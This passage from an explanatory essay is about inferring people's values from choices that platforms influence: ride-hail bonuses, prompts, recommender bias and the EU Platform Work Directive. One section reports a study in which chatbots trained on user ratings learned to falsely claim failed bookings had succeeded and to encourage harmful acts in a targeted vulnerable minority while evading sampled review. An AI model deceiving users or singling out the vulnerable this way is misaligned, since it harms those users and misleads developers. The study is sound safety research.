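Final reward has some appeal because people often understand what was good for them only afterwards. But it would let the system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in a single step, because he would approve of the change once it had happened. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which raters compare finished answers. An answer that wins raters over by flattering them or hiding a flaw can score as well as a good one.

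Initial reward gives the system nothing for Bob's later approval, but it can still lead a system to change someone's preferences. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it and value each further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing what he wants, but it does so by making him a poet.

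The natural shifts reward, which resembles the random-recommender part of the 2022 penalty, also fails in Derek's case. Without the assistant, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so by that standard the assistant should still push him. A rule against affecting how his preferences develop would stop this. But in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, a system under that rule can do nothing.

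They propose a more flexible rule called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It permits influence as long as the system scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other policy can improve on under one of those reward functions without doing worse under another. A tutor could pass this test if the student would approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system can't do anything useful under this rule, its developers should ask whether they ought to build it.

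The comparison assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how the system affects it. A value learner would have a harder task because it would have to estimate all of this from choices. Each of the eight objectives fails in at least one example, but this doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

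### Locking in an influenced preference

Optimizing initial reward can also hold people to the preferences they had when first measured, which matters especially when a value learner starts from a platform's records. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the learner first estimates his preferences. The estimate is accurate, and a system that optimizes for it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his old self by chance, the system will expose him to them again, because it uses his initial preferences and ignores his current objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

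The same could happen to the driver who came to enjoy late hours after months of chasing bonuses. Suppose a scheduling assistant learns her preferences from her most recent year on the app. It will fill her week with late shifts, which helps sustain her preference for them. Even if a month's holiday reminds her how much she liked having her evenings free, the assistant will steer her back to late shifts. It will preserve the bonuses' effect on her preferences even if the company has stopped paying them.

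Retraining the assistant doesn't necessarily help. If it has kept a user working late, her next choices will again show that she likes late hours, and the new estimate of her preferences will match the old one. Better choice data would not fix this, because the estimate is already right about what she currently wants.

Lock-in can harm someone even if a platform has not influenced them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then trains in many simulated conversations to satisfy those wants. When Charlie uses the chatbot, it may encourage the same patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

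Sometimes, though, a person wants her current preferences to bind her later self. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. An assistant that follows her initial preferences will refuse, while one that follows her current preferences will order the meal. Carroll and colleagues don't say which is right. A rule that always favoured the latest preference would protect Bob if he changed his mind, but it would make Alice's original request useless.

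### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbots often let people rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and companies can use these ratings for training without paying anyone to provide them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) tested what such training might lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. They also used language models to play the users, and in most settings this was Llama-3-8B-Instruct as well. In each round, they collected conversations and ratings, then trained the model to produce more replies like those that users had rated highly.

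Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see that the booking had not gone through, and they tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they not travel. A value learner that relied on the ratings would conclude that these users had got what they wanted.

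In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist and wanted support for things like drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage such behaviour. Because many real people would not reward this, Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only some users did. The model could read background notes that implied these users were gullible or too dependent on it, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

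Most of these results don't involve preference shifts. The therapy conversations contained only one reply from the model, so changing what the user would want later could not improve its ratings. The model got good ratings by supporting a wish the user already had. The closest case to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

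Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

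The simulated ratings are the weakest part of the study, since real users may respond quite differently. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority would have to respond as the simulated users did, because a model can learn to treat that minority differently from everyone else. This works only if the model can recognise them. The background notes made that fairly easy. A single conversation with a stranger would usually provide weaker clues, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversations with the same person would have far more information.

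## How to recover values from influenced choices

A long record of someone's behaviour can help a value learner work out how a company has influenced her, though it can also make her easier to manipulate. How much the learner can recover of her values depends on the kind of influence. It can often subtract the effect of a payment if the payment varied. If the company used a prompt, someone also has to decide which of her choices reflects her values. If the company has changed her tastes, there may be no uninfluenced tastes to recover.

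### Measuring with a bonus

Take the driver who stays for an extra hour on 27% of ordinary evenings and on 88% of evenings with a $12 bonus. A learner that saw only the bonus evenings, and didn't know about the bonus, mistook it for a liking for the work. Suppose the learner now gets both kinds of evening and a note of which is which. The logarithm of her odds of staying is about −1 without the bonus and 2 with it, so the bonus raised it by 3. In the logit model, a payment raises the log-odds by its size divided by the noise scale. The rest is arithmetic:

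Noise scale = $12 / 3 = $4

Value of staying without the bonus = −1 × $4 = −$4

Cost of the hour = $18 in fares + $4 = $22

These are the true figures. In the earlier calculation the learner had to be given the noise scale, but here it can measure that scale against the bonus, which is a known sum of money.

The method assumes that the bonus evenings are otherwise like the rest. Suppose the company pays the bonus only when it rains, and that driving in the rain raises the cost of the hour to $28. She then stays on 62% of bonus evenings, and the log-odds rise by only 1.5. The learner infers a noise scale of $8, twice the true value, and a cost of $26 for a dry evening. If the company picked the evenings by lottery, rain would be equally likely with or without the bonus, and the learner could also compare rainy evenings with the bonus to rainy evenings without it.

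It also assumes that she treats a bonus dollar like a fare dollar. Testing this requires a third bonus level, because some noise scale and some cost will fit any two percentages. With an $8 bonus, the model predicts that she stays 73% of the time. If she stays much more or less often than that, something in the model is wrong. For example, she may take any bonus as a sign of a busy night.

Even a perfect lottery takes many evenings to give a precise estimate. After 100 evenings with the bonus and 100 without, which is most of a driver's working year, the 95% range for the noise scale still runs from about $3.20 to $5.30. A company would therefore be tempted to pool data from many drivers. Suppose the hour costs half of them $22 and the other half $8, and a random bonus raises the share who stay from 60% to 94%. A learner that treats them all as one typical driver will infer a noise scale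 of $5.15 and a cost of about $16. That is close to the average cost of $15, and the lottery at least removes the absurd result in which drivers seem to dislike money, but $16 is far from the cost for either group.

### Choosing the next incentive

So far the learner has had to wait for someone else to vary the bonus. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) let the learner choose the incentives. Their learner is an "interested party", such as a teacher or a firm, that wants an agent to behave in a certain way. It can add rewards, up to a limit, but it can't give orders, and it doesn't know the agent's own reward function R.

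Many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour, and they call for different incentives. The interested party therefore picks one candidate and works out an incentive Δ that would produce more valuable behaviour if that candidate were right. It offers Δ, and the agent acts on R + Δ. If the agent does something unexpected, the candidate was wrong, and the response usually eliminates other candidates as well. The interested party then picks another candidate and tries again.

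Suppose a perfectly consistent driver logs off when an hour of driving pays $18, which means that she values that hour of her time at more than $18. The company then offers $6 extra and she stays, so she values it at less than $24. If she had left, that would have meant she values it at more than $24, and the company would have tried a larger sum.

Zhang and Parkes prove that their method finishes in a bounded number of rounds, and in their experiments, with up to 20 states and five actions, it needed very few rounds. But the method stops when the interested party has no better behaviour to aim for. Once the driver works the hour for $6, a company with $6 to spend gains nothing by finding out whether the hour costs her $19 or $23. A learner working for the driver would need to find out, because she should take the hour at $20 if it costs her $19 but not if it costs her $23.

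The method also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and ignores how its response will affect later incentives. A driver who turns down a trip hoping for a better offer violates that assumption, and the learner will overestimate her costs. A lottery is safer here too, because she has no reason to hold out if the odds of a bonus don't depend on her past choices. But she has to believe that the company sets the odds this way.

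Companies also face influences that they didn't record. A US patent, *Reinforcement learning method for driver incentives* (2024), describes a system for keeping "fading drivers" by sending them coupons, which pay out after a driver completes a set number of rides in a set period. The system first tests coupon policies on simulated drivers. One model picks a coupon, and a second model, the "confounding incentive policy", adds another incentive. A third model produces the driver's response to both, and another network scores the result.

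The second incentive presumably represents whatever else influenced the drivers when the company collected its data. Including it is more realistic than assuming that the coupon was the only influence, but the system has to infer it from the same behaviour it is trying to explain. A driver who likes the work and was under little hidden influence could leave the same record as one who dislikes it and was under a lot. The simulator may predict both drivers' behaviour well enough for a company that wants them to stay, without showing which of them likes the work.

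### Choices that survive a change of framing

A company can randomise a prompt as easily as a bonus. Suppose 1,000 drivers tap the log-off button one evening, and the company randomly shows half of them a prompt to keep driving. Of those who see it, 50% change their minds and continue, compared with 27% of those who don't see it. For drivers like the one above, the prompt raises the log-odds of continuing from −1 to 0, as a $4 bonus would have done.

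Also giving some of these drivers a $12 bonus would help show how the prompt works, as in the earlier example. But we can't learn from any experiment of this kind whether the 27% or the 50% is closer to what the drivers want. This question doesn't arise for a bonus, because more pay is a good reason to stay.

In *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007), Bernheim and Rangel note that standard economics assumes choice doesn't vary with surrounding conditions, such as what is on a screen. In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), they propose a way to manage without this assumption. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. A driver who goes home whatever is on the screen has unambiguously chosen going home over driving on. If she goes home when shown one screen but keeps driving when shown another,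 neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other.

This standard is cautious because it never overrules a choice that people make consistently, but it is hard to apply. Most records show each person on only one screen, so we can't tell who would have chosen differently on the other. The drivers in the logit model also make different choices from evening to evening, even when the screen stays the same. Taken literally, the standard would rule out almost every conclusion about them.

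*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn more when each person is observed only once. Of the drivers who saw no prompt, 27% continued. If the prompt only ever pushes people towards continuing, these drivers would also have continued with it, and the 50% of prompted drivers who logged off would also have logged off without it. Because a lottery assigned the screens, both percentages apply to the whole group. So 27% of drivers would continue either way, 50% would log off either way, and the other 23% would continue only if prompted.

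That leaves 77% who choose consistently. With Y(0) for the share who continue without the prompt and Y(1) for the share who continue with it, the proportion of consistent drivers who prefer to continue is:

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.50) ≈ 35%

Besides the lottery, this requires three assumptions. First, the prompt must not change the driver's preference between the two options. Telling her that demand is high may change it, because it gives her a reason to expect more pay. Second, no driver may react against the prompt. If some drivers log off because the prompt irritates them, they will look consistent whichever screen they get. Goldin and Reck show that such people bias the estimate towards one half. Here, the true share of consistent drivers who prefer to continue would then be below 35%.

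The third assumption is that people who choose the same thing on both screens want what they choose. It fails when someone makes the same mistake on both. A driver who forgets about wear on her car will overrate the next trip with or without a prompt. And if both versions of the screen highlight the "Keep driving" button, we can't learn the effect of the highlighting by comparing them.

### Drivers who follow the screen

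The prompt changed the choices of the remaining 23% of drivers, so their choices don't show what they prefer. The share of all drivers who would rather continue is between 27%, if none of these drivers would, and 50%, if all of them would. These limits are the two percentages we started with. If some drivers may react against the prompt, the limits widen to 0% and 77%.

To narrow these bounds, we need another assumption about the drivers who follow the screen. If we assume they have the same mix of preferences as the consistent drivers, the estimate for all drivers is 35%. Goldin and Reck think this assumption will often be wrong, because whatever makes people easy to sway may also be related to what they want.

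One remedy is to estimate preferences separately for groups of similar drivers, then combine the estimates. Suppose half the drivers are new. The prompt raises the share of new drivers who continue from 30% to 74%, but moves experienced drivers only from 24% to 26%. Among those who choose consistently, 54% of the new drivers and 24% of the experienced ones prefer to continue. Averaging the two groups equally gives 39% overall. The earlier figure was 35% because the prompt sways more of the new drivers, so fewer of them counted as consistent. The new figure is better only if, within each group, the drivers who follow the screen want the same things as those who don't.

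Another remedy is to use what Goldin and Reck call a decision quality instrument, which changes how easily people are swayed without changing what they want. For example, a company could give randomly chosen drivers more time to respond to a prompt. If fewer of them then follow it, the choices of those who stop following it show what they prefer. The method provides no direct evidence about the preferences of drivers who follow the prompt however much time they have.

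The reason the prompt works also matters. People who go along with it because they hardly care either way lose little if the learner gets their preference wrong. Tired drivers may go along with it because thinking is an effort, and a mistake could do them real harm.

Goldin and Reck tried their methods on an employer's pension plan, where some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. A sizable majority of the consistent employees, those whose choice didn't depend on the default, preferred to enrol. But employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol, so it would have been wrong to make the simplest assumption, that the two were unrelated. Employees who were likely to leave within two years were more likely than others to prefer not to enrol.

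### Correcting for what people saw

When a company decides what people see, the learner can give more weight to responses to items that the company was unlikely to show. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) borrows this method, called inverse propensity weighting, from medical statistics, which uses it because doctors may give a drug mostly to the patients they expect to benefit. The method divides each recorded response by the propensity, the probability that the person saw the item.

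Suppose a site has 1,000 viewers, half of them true-crime fans. It shows a true-crime video mostly to the fans and a cooking video to a random half of all viewers.

| Video and audience | Viewers | Chance of seeing it | Clicks | Clicks divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True crime, fans | 500 | 90% | 270 | 300 |
| True crime, others | 500 | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Cooking, everyone | 1,000 | 50% | 200 | 400 |

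The site showed each video 500 times. True crime got 275 clicks, or 55%, and cooking got 200, or 40%, so true crime looks more popular. After weighting, true crime has 350 clicks per 1,000 viewers and cooking has 400. These are the totals the site would have recorded, on average, if it had shown both videos to everybody. The five true crime clicks from people who aren't fans count ten times each, because they also represent the 450 similar viewers who never saw the video.

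The same correction can adjust for position. In the earlier case of two equally good videos, A got 300 clicks from first place and B got 172 from second. Dividing B's clicks by the second-place weight of 0.57 gives about 300, matching A's total. This works if position affects only whether people notice a video. If viewers also take a high position as a sign of quality, the site needs a different correction.

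A site that picks its recommendations partly at random can log the exact probability of showing each video. When people find videos themselves, the learner has to estimate how likely they were to find each one from recorded data about them. If something unrecorded affects both which videos people find and which they like, it will distort the inferred values.

If a video has no chance of being shown, no weight can make up for the missing clicks, and the learner has to guess from similar videos or similar viewers. A very small chance is nearly as bad. Suppose 30% of viewers would click on a video, but each of the 1,000 viewers has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it. About three times in four, nobody clicks, and the estimate is zero. A single click counts as 1,000 and puts the estimate at 100%. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but the site has data from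 only one. Engineers often cap the weights, accepting some bias in return for steadier estimates.

This seriously limits the use of trip records. If a dispatch system always sends a request to the driver it ranks first, no other driver has a chance of getting it. To overcome this limit, the company would have to randomly send some requests to the second or third driver on the list, which would make some riders wait longer.

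### Tastes with no untouched starting point

All of these corrections assume that what the person wants stays fixed while the company varies the pay, the screen or the list. If months of bonuses have given a driver a taste for evening work, a new lottery might show that the least she would accept for the extra hour has fallen from $22 to $14. That would accurately measure her present values, but working out what the bonuses did requires knowing what she would have wanted without them.

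A driver's choices in her first week on an app may not show what she valued before any platform influenced her, because she may have already driven for another company. Similarly, a new user of a video site has probably spent years on others. People who never join are also a poor comparison, since they differ from those who do.

Carroll and colleagues state that any recommender will have some influence on preferences, so a company that chooses a recommender also chooses an influence on its users. Even the random recommender they use for comparison only approximates having no influence. They list a few kinds of preference change they are prepared to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag whatever differs too much from these, without claiming to know which changes are good. Since no such list is likely to be complete, the method will sometimes penalise a harmless change, such as a viewer's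 new enthusiasm for chess. The method has to predict how people will respond to a recommender none of them has used, so its forecasts should be more reliable if the company has already tried many different ones.

An experiment can still measure the difference between two influences. Suppose a company pays late-night bonuses to a random half of its new drivers for six months and then stops. If those drivers will then work late for $3 an hour less than the others, the bonuses had a lasting effect on their tastes or habits. But the other half used the same app, with the same maps and messages, so the pay they accept doesn't show what drivers would want without any influence. People also get their tastes from families, friends and earlier jobs, and nobody proposes to remove those influences. To remove only the platform's influence, a learner needs a specification of which influences belong to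 the person, and choice data can't provide one.

### Asking people what they want

People can also say what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what users said with what they chose on Twitter in early 2023. They asked roughly 800 users what they thought of tweets from the platform's engagement-based feed and from a chronological one. The engagement-based feed contained more tweets that expressed anger or hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

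A value learner trained on engagement would therefore have misjudged these users' political tastes, according to their own answers. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see, which reduced angry and hostile material. They warn that this could also reinforce echo chambers, since people may ask to see less from those they disagree with. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the aim is to give people what they say they want.

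The answers can be wrong as well. A viewer may say she wants fewer celebrity videos because she thinks she should, yet still enjoy them. In experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, viewers' ratings moved towards the prediction on the screen, so a platform can influence answers just as it can influence clicks. If a site has changed a viewer's tastes, she will also report her new tastes.

Zhang and Parkes add that some questions are too hard to answer reliably. A driver can say whether she likes airport trips, but would struggle to say what each hour in each district is worth to her. They also object that direct questions are intrusive, and that a firm that can't tell people what to do is unlikely to get them to complete a long questionnaire. A driver also has an incentive to overstate her answer if a company asks for the lowest pay she would accept.

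Questions about what people want also have to state the conditions. A driver who says she wants to be home by seven and then works until eight for a $12 bonus hasn't contradicted herself if she was assuming ordinary pay when she answered.

Stated answers are most useful for the question that the prompt experiment left open. Before the shift, a researcher could ask drivers whether they would want to continue after a certain hour at a certain rate. If their answers matched what drivers did without the prompt, that would be a reason to treat the 27% as the better guide. The match wouldn't be conclusive, because drivers learn during the shift how tired they are. Asking them the next day whether they were glad they had stayed would help, though by then they would also know how much they had earned.

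### Records that outsiders need

To make these corrections for drivers, an outsider would need to know the pay attached to each offer, the layout and wording of the screen, and the driver's response, including refusals and first taps on the log-off button. She would also need the rule or the odds the company used to choose that offer and screen for that driver. Without them, she couldn't tell whether a bonus was assigned at random or aimed at reluctant drivers.

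Drivers see much less. According to Binns and colleagues, Uber's app doesn't show British drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking the passenger. In December 2024, Uber began showing them its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

The data requests that Binns and colleagues used go much further, because the files come from Uber's internal systems and can include the scores it gives people. Most of the files are tables from different parts of those systems, and they are hard to read. The researchers worked out what the columns meant from Uber's guidance, drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers, and then built a tool to join the tables. One driver's files can't show what Uber offered anyone else, so the researchers had to combine many drivers' files. Even the combined files contain only what Uber chose to record.

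### What the Platform Work Directive gives workers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, would give workers in the EU more. Its best-known rule presumes that platform workers are employees when the facts indicate that the company directs and controls them. Its rules on automated systems also cover self-employed people, so a driver could use most of them without winning a case about her employment status.

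Those rules apply to systems that make or support decisions about who gets each job and what it pays. The platform must tell workers the system's main parameters and how important each one is, including how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the decisions. It must give workers a short version of this information by their first working day and before changes that affect their working conditions, and a detailed version whenever they ask. A company that set pay using drivers' past acceptances would have to disclose this if acceptances were a main parameter.

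A worker can also ask for an explanation of a particular decision. She has a right, free of charge, to take with her the data her work generated in these systems, including ratings, or to have the platform send it directly to someone else, such as a rival app, a union or a group of researchers. In a court case under the directive, judges must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

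This is still less than a value learner would need. A list of main parameters doesn't give the pay formula, and the directive doesn't mention the probabilities used in a company's experiments. A driver's portable data should include the trips she refused, but it is less clear whether it would include the wording of every prompt she saw. The directive covers only people who work through platforms, not viewers of a video site.

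Some of its protections also limit what a company may learn. A platform may not collect a worker's data when she isn't working or offering to work, and it may not use automated systems to process data about her emotional or psychological state. Uber could not, for example, track a driver's free evenings to estimate what she gives up by working. This might make the estimate of her values worse, but most drivers would presumably accept that.

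Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four member states missed the deadline, and unions feared that some governments would weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444.hu, 2026), a Hungarian news report, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

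On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can now take countries that missed the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over delays to a directive on whistle-blowers. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting to see whether it will. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so in most of the EU, drivers who want their records must still rely mainly on the older right to request a copy of their personal data.
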